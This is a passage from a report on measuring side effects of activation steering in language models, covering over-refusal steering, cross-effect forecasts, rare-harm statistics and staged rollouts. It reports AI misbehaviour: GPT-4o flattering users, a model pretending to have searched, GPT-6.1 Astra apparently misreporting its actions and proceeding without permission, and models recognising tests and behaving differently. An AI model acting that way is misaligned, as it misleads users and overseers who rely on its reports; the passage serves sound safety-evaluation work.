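One set of experiments tested steering on over-refusal, in which a model rejects harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The experiments used five methods to steer four open models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, to reject fewer of these requests. The steering was meant to preserve refusal of requests that really are harmful, and every method in the main results included some provision for this.

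General specificity mostly held, with a significant loss for only one combination of method and model. Control specificity mostly held too. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B was safe on 97% of plainly harmful requests, and four of the five methods changed that figure by no more than 4 percentage points. But robust specificity failed in all 20 combinations of model and method. Goyal and Daumé tested it by combining 100 harmful requests with 25 known prompts for evading safeguards, and steering reduced the share of safe responses by between 5 and 30 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share fell from 55% to between 25% and 36%, depending on the method.

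Goyal and Daumé's proposed explanation is that disguised harmful requests produce activations close to those of harmless requests, so an intervention that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests also affects the disguised ones. If so, adding more plainly harmful requests to the test set would not have revealed the problem.

The three parts of specificity also apply to the flattery clamp. General specificity would mean the assistant still answers factual questions correctly. Control specificity would mean it stays kind to users who say they are upset. Robust specificity would mean it also stays kind to users who show distress indirectly, through jokes or a string of late-night messages about work. Nobody has tested steering's effect on warmth in this way, but the results for refusal suggest that problems with indirect distress would be the easiest to miss.

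The side effects of steering can also depend on the language of the prompt. Yang and colleagues compared steering on English prompts with steering on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. Steering often produced the target concept about as well in the other languages, but the side effects tended to be worse, particularly in fluency and in whether the answer addressed the request. A lab that checked only whether steering still produced the target concept in Korean might miss these side effects.

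Developers also increasingly use models as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with software tools, although they usually set steering strengths in ordinary chat. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured what happens to the dose. Pharmacologists describe a drug's potency by its EC₅₀, the concentration that produces half of the maximum effect. Pinto steered each model at a range of strengths in both settings, fitted an S-shaped curve to the responses, and compared the midpoints:

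shift = EC₅₀ as an agent − EC₅₀ in chat

Pinto ran eight tests on six models, comparing the half-effect steering strength in chat with that in agent use, and considered six of the tests reliable. Four of the six showed a clear fall from chat to agent use, one showed no clear change, and one, on Llama 3.1 8B, showed a rise from 4.84 to 5.85 that became uncertain under a stricter analysis. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, the strength fell from 33.0 to 20.6. Gemma 3 12B as an agent needed only 62% of its chat strength. A coefficient set in chat would therefore be too weak for Llama as an agent and too strong for the other two models.

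Comparing the effects at a single strength would have been misleading, because the effect on Llama as an agent ranged from 7% to 111% of the effect in chat, depending on the strength. In one of the excluded tests, the agent's response was almost complete at a strength of 30 but had vanished at 43 because the model's text had broken down. Because of this collapse, the fitted curve showed the largest apparent rise in half-effect strength in the study. Pinto also tried and failed to predict the shifts.

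Pinto measured the intended effect of steering, so these results are only indirect evidence about side effects. If side effects generally grow with the intended effect, as Yang and colleagues found, then a model that responds more strongly to steering when acting as an agent will probably also have more side effects in that role. An agent can also act on its mistakes, for example by deleting a file, whereas a chatbot would only give bad advice.

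In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) studied willingness to take risks in four open models. They steered the models with the same vectors at the same strengths, once while the models filled in questionnaires and once while they performed tasks that involved risk. The steering changed the models' answers and behaviour largely separately. Asking a steered assistant whether it is still kind to users might therefore save a lab effort, but the answer would be weak evidence of how it behaves.

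### Small models, short tests and model judges

Apart from Claude 3 Sonnet, which is now old, the models in these experiments are open, and most have fewer than 13 billion parameters. There is some evidence that steering harms larger models less. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Auto Steer lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points compared with prompting in the 8-billion-parameter model, and by 13 in the 70-billion-parameter model. However, Siu and colleagues found that social behaviours remained the most sensitive to one kind of steering in Qwen models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Neither result is much help in predicting how steering would affect the far more capable models that companies now sell.

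The tests are also too small to find rare harm. Each method in *Mind the Performance Gap* produced 2,394 answers per model, enough to measure a 20-point loss of accuracy. In the running example, 2,394 conversations would contain on average 0.5 dismissive replies to users in distress without the clamp and 1.4 with it. The researchers would probably see at most two such replies and would have no reason to suspect the clamp.

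These experiments do not measure delayed harm. Some include conversations or tasks with several steps, but none follows real users over time. The tutoring program that encourages pupils too much might score well on every measure described here.

The researchers often used other language models to judge the answers. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to score how clearly an answer expressed a concept, and *Mind the Performance Gap* used it to score coherence and style. Judges can disagree by more than the effect under study. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, GPT-5.2 judged 95.5% of LlavaGuard's replies to one set of prompts unsafe before steering, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 91.0% unsafe. That 4.5-point gap is larger than the 3.5-point improvement from the intervention, as measured with GPT-5.2.

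Using the same judge for both versions of a model removes some of this error only if the judge makes the same mistakes about both. The flattery clamp makes replies plainer, so a judge that tends to mistake plain replies for dismissive ones would misjudge the clamped version more often. It would then report a side effect even if users in distress were getting equally good help.

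## Forecasting before release, and what tests cannot catch

A developer testing an intervention has to decide which side effects to look for. Forecasts could narrow the search, and in 2026 researchers found that they could predict some side effects from the unsteered model alone. Testing also has to cover harms that nobody forecast. When a test finds no harm, the developer can calculate the highest rate of harm consistent with that result. At that rate, a product with millions of conversations a day could still produce thousands of harmful replies.

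### How 67 behaviours affect one another

The most systematic measurements come from *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, in which Ong, Sim and colleagues tested 67 behaviours, such as empathy, thoroughness and strictness in refusing risky requests. They used three open models (Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B). For each behaviour, they built a steering vector from about 50 pairs of prompts, applied it at five strengths, and sampled four replies to each of 96 test prompts at each strength. This produced about 128,000 replies per model across all behaviours. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

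The results form a table, the cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. To fill in one entry, the researchers took a single prompt and fitted a straight line to the scores for the measured behaviour as the steering coefficient α increased. The slope of that line is

β = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

where s is the score of one reply, ᾱ is the average coefficient, and the sums run over the prompt's 20 replies. The matrix entry M is the average of β over all 96 prompts. A positive entry means that steering towards the first behaviour also increases the second. Some vectors tolerate much higher coefficients than others before the text breaks down, so the researchers multiplied each slope by the width of the usable range to get a total change in score.

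Between 47 and 52 of the vectors in each model reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. Among the pairs tested with these vectors, 33 to 50% showed a side effect too large to attribute to chance, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest change in Gemma 3 4B was 1.09 points, when steering the model to explain its policies more clearly also made it offer more unrequested suggestions.

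One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in each matrix. Vectors that made a model elaborate more also made it show more initiative and give more examples, while vectors that made it terse reduced both. A lab could therefore predict many side effects by checking whether an intervention makes replies fuller or shorter. Safety behaviours followed this pattern less closely in the two Gemma models, so the check is least reliable there.

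Developers often check for side effects by measuring the cosine similarity of steering vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. But cosine similarity is the same in both directions, and side effects are not. Where steering A changed B and steering B changed A, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26% of pairs. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit more uncertainty, but steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough, so any symmetrical measure must get one of the two effects wrong. The best version of cosine similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction did not help to predict its effect on refusals, so a lab can't assume that a vector is safe just because it points away from refusal.

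### Predicting an entry without steering

Ong and colleagues then tried to predict the matrix from ordinary, unsteered replies, using between 1,288 and 2,039 per model. For each behaviour they trained a probe, r, a list of weights that turns the activations at a later layer into an estimate of the judge's score. They also trained a matrix, W, to predict the activations at that later layer from those at the layer where steering takes place. The forecast for steering vector v is

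M̂ = ⟨Wv, r⟩

Multiplying v by W estimates what the added vector becomes by the later layer. The angle brackets mean multiplying the result by r entry by entry and summing the products. This sum estimates how much the added vector will raise or lower the score. Because v and r play different roles, the forecast for A's effect on B can differ from the forecast for B's effect on A.

The researchers tested the method on vectors whose measured side effects they had withheld. Among the tenth of side effects that it predicted to be largest, it got the direction right in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Cosine similarity was nearly as accurate, at 66 to 75% for its own top tenth, and on pairs that both methods could handle, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Unlike cosine similarity, the new method can cover behaviours for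 which nobody has a working steering vector.

The forecast was worse at finding the largest side effects than simply ranking behaviours by how much they moved, on average, under all the other vectors. If a lab had time to check five behaviours for each new vector, between 2.1 and 2.7 of the five chosen by this ranking would be among the largest tenth of side effects, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 using the forecast and about 0.5 picking at random. Some behaviours are easy to disturb whatever the developer steers. But a lab can use this ranking only if it has already steered the same model in many ways and measured the results.

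### Predictions from SAE features

Before choosing a feature to clamp, a lab would want to know which features have narrow effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tested this on 300 features in each of four models, the largest of which was Llama 3.1 8B. Duan added each feature's direction to the activations at a fixed strength, then measured stability and collateral spread. Stability was how consistent the direction of the change in the model's next-word scores was across texts. Collateral spread was the number of features at a later layer that changed noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the next word.

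Duan then predicted both collateral spread and stability from statistics that require no steering, such as how close other features' directions are to a feature's own and how strongly that direction affects the next word. The predictions beat simple baselines in all four models. In a further test on new texts, the Llama features Duan predicted to be clean had about a quarter less collateral spread than those predicted to be messy, but were no more stable. In Pythia 70M, a very small model, the clean features were more stable but did not clearly have less spread. The most useful statistic varied from model to model, so a lab would have to refit the method for each model and SAE.

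Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, used similar geometry to predict how large a steering coefficient a feature needs, rather than its side effects. They looked for the smallest coefficient that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, features in crowded neighbourhoods tended to need smaller coefficients, with a rank correlation as strong as −0.55. The relationship disappeared in layers near the end of Gemma 2 2B and did not hold in the same form in Qwen3 8B. Their explanation is that adding one feature's direction also pushes its neighbours, so a smaller push is enough when those neighbours promote the same behaviour.

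The same mechanism could also cause side effects, because some neighbouring features will represent something else. In GPT-2 small, Duan found that features in crowded neighbourhoods disturbed more features downstream. The features that are easiest to steer might therefore be the least precise, although their lower dose might offset this. Khan and colleagues leave this question to future work, and nobody seems to have measured dose and side effects on the same features.

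Both studies provide only indirect evidence about the flattery clamp in the running example. They added features, while the clamp turns one down. Duan also measured changes in internal features and next-word scores, not in finished replies.

### From a forecast to a list of harms to watch

A lab could use these forecasts to decide what to test before release and what to count afterwards. For the flattery clamp, it would start with the behaviours that steering usually disturbs most in its model, then forecast whether each will rise or fall. The direction matters because a loss of empathy could harm users and a gain probably would not. If the forecast was for a loss of empathy, the lab would define a dismissive reply, check that its judge could recognise one, collect conversations with upset users, and measure how often such replies occur without the clamp. Ong and colleagues suggest using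 forecasts to choose what to audit, but the rest of this procedure is a proposal that nobody has tested on a product.

Such a list would be incomplete even for behaviours the researchers measured. Flagging the 10% of side effects with the largest forecasts caught only 18 to 23% of the side effects that turned out to be largest. Flagging half of all side effects raised this to 62 to 69%, but a list that long barely narrows the search.

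Forecasts also cover only behaviours that someone has thought to name. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault that OpenAI had not been tracking when it released GPT-5.1. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. A list drawn up in advance would probably have included deception in general, but it is unlikely to have named this behaviour.

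The cross-effect matrix can also miss rare harm, because it measures changes in average scores. In the running example, the clamp adds 4 dismissive replies per 10,000 conversations. Even if each of those replies fell from the top of a four-point empathy scale to the bottom, the average over all conversations would fall by only 0.0012 points. The smallest change that Ong and colleagues could typically detect was about 0.1 points. Testing only conversations with users in distress would be much more sensitive. If these made up 1 in 100 conversations, their average score could fall by 0.12 points, which is just about detectable.

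### What a test with no harms rules out

If a lab runs n independent tests and sees no harm, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the rate of harm is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) for small p and equals 5% when np is about 3. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, the rule has been in the medical literature since 1975, and regulators require it for harms that did not appear in a drug's trials.

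If the assistant in the running example produced no case of some harm in 10,000 test prompts, the harm could still occur in 3 of every 10,000 conversations, or 3,000 times a day. Read the other way, the rule gives the number of prompts needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case:

| Rate of harm | Test prompts needed | Cases a day in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 |
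| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 10 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 |

The upper limit is not an estimate of the rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make a harm look more common than it is. If a drug caused no liver failure in 1,708 trial patients, the median number for standard medicines, the rule would give an upper limit of about 1 in 570 even if the true rate were 1 in a million.

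The rule also works only when the harm rarely or never occurs without the intervention. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller after its approval, planned to follow 1,250 patients. If none of them had developed liver problems, the rule would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases in such a population even without the drug, so they added a comparison group. Dismissive replies also occur without the clamp, so the lab has to compare the rates with and without it.

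*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends that whenever a study reports no harm, readers check how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they followed and for how long. For a language model, thoroughness depends mainly on the judge. If the judge recognises only half of the harmful replies, the upper limit on their rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

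The rule of three also requires the tests to be independent. Ong and colleagues collected 1,920 replies for each vector, but from only 96 prompts. If none of those replies had shown a particular harm, treating them as independent would give an upper limit of 3/1,920, or about 0.16%, on its rate. But if the harm depends mainly on what the user asks, 20 replies to one prompt are little better than one, and the limit is closer to 3/96, or about 3%. The limit is also higher for small groups of users, because fewer prompts test them. If 10,000 prompts include only 200 in Korean, and none produces the harm, its rate among Korean speakers could still be as high as 1.5%.

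Finally, the limit applies only to the kinds of conversation from which the lab drew its prompts. Suppose the prompts leave out long late-night exchanges about work, which make up 0.1% of real traffic, or 10,000 conversations a day. The test then sets no limit on harm in those conversations. Adding more prompts of the kinds already included would lower the calculated limit without making the people in those conversations any safer.

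### Estimating harms too rare to observe

Running 3 million prompts for each intervention is expensive, so several research groups have tried to estimate rare harms from smaller tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, started from the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one in 1 of 200 attempts. They call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability, and measuring it helps estimate risk even when every reply in an ordinary test would have been safe.

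They transformed each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

and took the ten highest scores in the test set. Statistical theory suggests that among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score increases. The researchers fitted that line and extended it to estimate the riskiest query in a much larger set. From 1,000 queries, for example, they could estimate the worst of 100,000.

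When the researchers extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological instructions came within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for events missing from the test, but with a forecast of 1% for the riskiest query, the true value could still be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. They tested extrapolations of up to about a thousandfold, which is what a lab would need to get from 10,000 prompts to one day of the assistant's traffic. The method can also take a lot of computation, since one experiment sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries. It assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and the researchers did not study what happens when they don't.

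*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses steering to estimate how often a model gives rare harmful replies. The researchers steer the model to make it less safe, so that harmful replies become common enough to count, then weight each reply to correct for how much more likely steering made it. With 500 samples, they can estimate the rate of a harm that occurs in about 1 in 10,000 replies. Ordinary sampling would need 30,000 replies for a good chance of seeing it once. But each estimate is for a single query, so a lab would still need to know how often users send queries like it.

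*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event, a needlessly long or repetitive reply. At each stage, the method keeps the prompts with the longest replies and generates similar prompts for the next stage. It then multiplies the probabilities of the stages, so three stages that each keep 1 prompt in 10 correspond to an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000. As few as 200 replies were enough for an estimate. However, the researchers built the prompts from tokens using a mathematical rule to make the calculation possible, and they say the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

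None of these studies estimated the side effects of an intervention in a product. A lab could apply any of the three methods to its model with and without the flattery clamp and compare the results, but the comparison would be of little use without realistic queries from users in distress.

### Testing on recent conversations

OpenAI has tried to avoid unrealistic prompts by using real ones. Williams and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed this use, removed identifying information, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. They had a new model write the next reply, then used a language model to search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and count known ones. After release, they repeated the counts on real traffic and compared the results with the forecasts. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations and four releases in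 the GPT-5 series.

For misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 84% of cases. In the categories where the researchers could also use OpenAI's older tests, built from prompts that had previously caused trouble, the simulation was right in 92% of cases and the older tests in 54%. The simulation's forecasts of the actual rates were usually within a factor of two to five. But for GPT-5.4, these forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model, because many rates hardly changed.

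The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on the calculator fault. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. For emotional reliance, a category closer to the harm in the running example, it predicted 10.6 and the real figure was 32.1. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how its software tools behaved, rather than to changes in what users asked. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. When they replaced recent conversations with a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which gives some idea of how much outdated prompts reduce accuracy.

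Real conversations also make it harder for a model to notice that it is being tested and behave differently. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labeled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

A lab could use the same method to test an intervention by generating each reply twice, with and without steering. Any flaw in the simulation would affect both versions, so some of the error should cancel out when the lab compares them. This advantage is plausible but unproven, because OpenAI tested successive models rather than steered ones.

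Sample size still limits what testing can detect. With about 700,000 conversations, Williams and colleagues calculated that they could expect to detect a new kind of misbehaviour that occurred in at least 1 in 35,000 replies. The rule of three gives a much lower rate, about 1 in 230,000, but it requires only one case to appear. Their figure is higher because they assumed that their search would need ten cases to recognise an unfamiliar problem, and they allowed for several new problems at once. At the assistant's volume of use, a harm just below their threshold could occur almost 300 times a day.

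The researchers suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where trouble is likely and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. If 1% of the assistant's users are in distress, testing 10,000 conversations with them gives as much information about this harm as testing a million chosen at random. The lab would have to find those users first, and the test would leave out anyone the lab's classifier missed.

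The simulation also generates only one reply per conversation. An earlier version of the model wrote the previous replies, so a clamped assistant would be answering users who had been talking to a more flattering one. In a real product, the clamp would affect the conversation from the first reply, and some users might give up before saying anything was wrong. The simulation also cannot detect harm that develops over weeks, such as the encouraging tutor's effect on exam results.

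## Staged release with an unsteered comparison group

Some side effects appear only in real use. A lab can limit the damage by giving the intervention to a few users first and widening the release in stages. At each stage, it needs a comparison group of similar users who get the same model at the same time without the intervention. Otherwise it can't tell side effects from the effects of changes in the season, the news or the people using the product.

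Software companies already release ordinary features this way, and health agencies have statistical methods for monitoring a new vaccine while people are still receiving it. Combining the two to monitor steering is a proposal, although researchers have run a large randomised trial of a steered model on volunteers.

### What to record for each exposure

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained for weeks that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. On 4 March the company reduced how long the model reasons by default. From 26 March a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April the company added an instruction to keep replies short. Each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so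 together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce, and staff needed over a week to find and confirm its cause.

None of these changes was steering, but steering could cause the same confusion. To separate the effects of overlapping changes, a lab needs a record of what it applied to each conversation.

| What to record | Why the lab needs it |
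|---|---|
| Model version | The same intervention can have different side effects in another model |
| Version of the vector, or of the SAE and feature | A recomputed vector is a new intervention |
| Layer | The effect depends on which layers follow |
| Coefficient or clamp value | This is the nominal dose |
| Trigger, including the classifier's version and verdict | The lab can find conversations that met the condition but did not get the intervention |
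| Tokens affected, and by how much | A clamp's real dose varies with the input |
| Time | The lab can match a harm against everything else that changed |
| Product and hardware | A fault may occur in only one of them |
| Language | An average over all languages can hide harm in one |
| Assigned group | The lab can check that the random split worked |

Hardware is on the list because of an earlier episode in which three infrastructure bugs in Claude produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, and the reports did not point to any single cause (InfoQ, 2025). In the worst hour, one of the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A lab steering Sonnet at the time could easily have mistaken the symptoms for side effects of the steering vector.

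The lab should keep most of this record for the comparison group too. For a conditional intervention, it can run the classifier on every conversation and steer a random half of those flagged. Comparing the steered half with the unsteered half removes the bias of comparing flagged conversations with ordinary traffic. The lab can also log how active the flattery feature is in unclamped conversations, then compare clamped and unclamped users whose opening messages activated it equally. Later messages are less suitable for matching because the clamp may already have changed what the user says.

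A company making many changes at once can partly automate the search for the one that caused a fault. *An Intelligent, End-To-End Analytics Service for Safe Deployment in Large-Scale Cloud Infrastructure* describes Gandalf, a Microsoft system that compares each sign of a fault with the time and place of every current software release, ranks the likely causes and recommends whether to stop a release. A lab could use such a system for steering only if it logged each new steering coefficient as carefully as new code.

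### A randomised trial inside each stage

In an ordinary staged release, a company gives the new version to everyone in one group, watches for trouble and moves on to a larger group. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) explains why Microsoft found this inadequate. Crash rates and usage vary so much from day to day that comparing the periods before and after a release reliably reveals only changes of about 10% or more. Microsoft therefore began running a randomised trial within each stage, a method it calls controlled rollout. Outside events affect users with and without the new version equally, so the company can often detect changes of less than 1%.

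The researchers examined hundreds of these trials in Microsoft Office. In the two stages limited to employees, 35% of the trials showed a significant change in a guardrail metric, a measure that a release must not make worse, such as the crash rate. In 79% of those cases, the change was detectable within three days, though dismissive replies, a possible side effect of steering, are harder to count than crashes.

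Random assignment does not make early users representative. When Microsoft tested a new default view for Word on Android phones, most of the volunteers who commented said they really liked it. The trial data showed that use rose among people who created or edited documents, about 30% of the group, but fell among those who only read them. Results from volunteers and staff could mislead a lab about the flattery clamp in the same way, since people testing an assistant at work will rarely be in distress.

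Before releasing the clamp, the lab can split users at random and leave both groups unsteered. If it then finds more dismissive replies in one group than chance would explain, something is wrong with the assignment or the grading. During the release, it should check the group sizes. Suppose it splits users evenly and its logs contain 100,000 unsteered users but only 98,000 steered ones. Chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in 100,000. Perhaps the steered model sometimes fails before the system writes a log entry, in which case the missing users may be the ones who had the worst experience. Xia and colleagues warn that a mismatch like this usually invalidates the comparison.

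### The GPT-4o release

A comparison group is also of little use if the lab measures the wrong outcome. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, through further training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

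Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in a randomised comparison seemed to like it. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the model.

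The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals clearly showed that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

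A larger randomised comparison would probably have made things worse, because people often like being flattered and more data would have made the favourable result look more certain. With the flattery clamp, by contrast, the developer would expect ratings to fall as flattery falls, and might ignore a drop caused partly by dismissive replies to upset users. The developer needs to measure that harm directly, separately from whether users are pleased.

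In 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user comparisons look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes offer a new model to volunteers first. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over the model's behaviour. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was not always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. The decision fits the 2025 promise, but the report does not show that the promise led to it.

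### How many conversations the lab must grade

If a harm occurs at rate p₀ without the intervention and p₁ with it, and both rates are low, the number of conversations needed in each group is about

n = 7.85 × (p₀ + p₁) / (p₁ − p₀)²

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% chance of a false alarm, counting both directions, and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. For the flattery clamp, n is about 39,000, the same as for the equivalent drug trial. At a 1% release, the assistant has 100,000 steered conversations a day, so the lab would have enough conversations in under ten hours.

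Xia and colleagues also give a common shortcut for sample size, 16 times the variance divided by the square of the difference. A lab should be careful with it when a harm is rare, because the variance is then roughly equal to the rate, and the steered group's variance is three times the other group's. Using only the variance of unsteered traffic would give 20,000 conversations, about half the number the lab needs.

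The lab would need many more conversations if the clamp harms only a small group. Suppose dismissive replies increase from 2 to 6 per 10,000 in Korean conversations, which make up 1% of traffic, and stay at 2 everywhere else. Over all traffic, the rate is then 2.04 per 10,000 with the clamp and 2 without it. The difference is a hundredth of what it was, and because the formula squares it, the lab would need about 200 million conversations in each group. If it analysed Korean separately, it would again need only 39,000 per group. A 1% release produces 1,000 steered Korean conversations a day, so collecting them would take about 39 days.

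Behaviour can differ this much between groups in practice. According to Anthropic figures that Willison quoted in May 2026, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. An average may therefore reveal little about one kind of conversation, although these figures compare topics and don't measure the effects of an intervention.

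If the lab tested 100 language and topic groups at the usual 5% level, it would expect five false alarms even if there were no real side effects. Testing each group at the 0.05% level would keep the chance of any false alarm at about 5%, but each group would then need about 93,000 conversations. For Korean, collecting them would take 93 days instead of 39. The lab can keep the wait shorter by using forecasts and earlier complaints to choose, before release, a few groups to test.

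Unsteered conversations are plentiful at a 1% release, so the lab can save time by grading ten of them for every steered one. It then needs only about 30,000 steered conversations, and the Korean comparison takes 30 days, but the lab has to grade about 330,000 conversations in total instead of 78,000.

All these figures assume that conversations are independent, but conversations with the same user are correlated. Statisticians usually correct for this by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conversations per user and ρ is that correlation. With 20 conversations per user, even a correlation of 0.05 nearly doubles the required sample size. Grader errors increase it further.

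### Why daily checks cause false alarms

A lab would want to look at the results before the 39 days are over, but each look is another chance for random variation to resemble a side effect. If an intervention has no effect and the lab tests at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. If the lab kept testing forever, it would be certain to get a false alarm eventually.

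Vaccine researchers have the same problem, because they want to detect a harm while people are still being vaccinated. Since 2005 the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a collaboration between US health authorities and healthcare providers, has monitored new vaccines with rapid cycle analysis, repeating a test every week or so as records arrive. The usual test is the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) describes the version for rare events, whose counts follow a Poisson distribution.

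Let c be the number of harmful replies so far in the steered group, and μ the number expected if the intervention had no effect. If the intervention multiplies the rate by R, the observed count is more probable than it would be with no effect by a factor of

e^((1 − R)μ) × R^c

This factor is largest when R equals c/μ, the increase actually observed. Substituting that value and taking the logarithm gives the test statistic for any c above μ:

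LLR = μ − c + c ln(c/μ)

After 10,000 steered conversations, the lab expects 2 dismissive replies. If it finds 6, the statistic is 2.6. After 20,000 conversations, it expects 4, and if it finds 12, the statistic is 5.2. The observed count is three times the expected count in both cases, but the second case provides twice as much evidence because it has twice as much data.

The threshold depends on how long the lab plans to monitor, measured by the number of events it would expect if there were no effect. For a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole period, Kulldorff and Silva calculated a threshold of 3.47 for a plan that ends at 10 expected events, 3.63 for 20 and 4.32 for 1,000. At all three thresholds, 12 events when 4 were expected would be a signal, but 6 when 2 were expected would not.

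With the threshold of 3.63, a single dismissive reply among the first 49 conversations would trigger an alarm. Kulldorff and Silva therefore recommend requiring a minimum of three to six events. If the lab requires three and plans to stop at 20 expected events, the threshold falls to 3.29. The test would then almost certainly detect a threefold increase, on average after 2.53 expected events. That is about 13,000 steered conversations, or three hours at a 1% release. Detecting the same increase in Korean alone would take about 13 days on average. The test is much weaker against small effects and would detect a 50% increase only about half the time under the same plan.

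Part of the gain over the 39-day calculation comes from looking only for increases and treating the normal rate as known. Treating the normal rate as known is risky. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, an account of the Datalink's early work, describes a trial run in which an older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures in children than its replacement, the reverse of what the researchers expected from earlier studies. Recorded seizure rates had changed a lot over time, probably because data collection had improved. An AI lab that compared this month's dismissive replies with last year's could make the same mistake if it had improved its grader in between.

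A comparison group served at the same time avoids this, but its own count is also subject to chance. There is a version of MaxSPRT for this case. If c of n harmful replies come from the steered group and the groups are the same size, the statistic is

LLR = c ln(2c/n) + (n − c) ln(2(n − c)/n)

With 12 dismissive replies in the steered group and 4 in the comparison group, this gives only 2.1, compared with 5.2 when the lab treats the 4 as a known expectation. If the comparison group were ten times as large and had 40 dismissive replies, the statistic would be 4.5. So for a small release, a large comparison group provides most of the benefit of a known rate without relying on old data.

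Kulldorff and Silva's thresholds apply to continuous monitoring with a known rate, so a lab with another design has to calculate its own. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022) explains how to do this by simulation. The lab simulates a harmless release perhaps a million times, records the highest value the statistic reaches in each run, and picks the lowest threshold that no more than 5% of runs exceed. This corrects only for repeated looks at one harm, so a lab that watches 20 harms still has to divide the permitted error among them.

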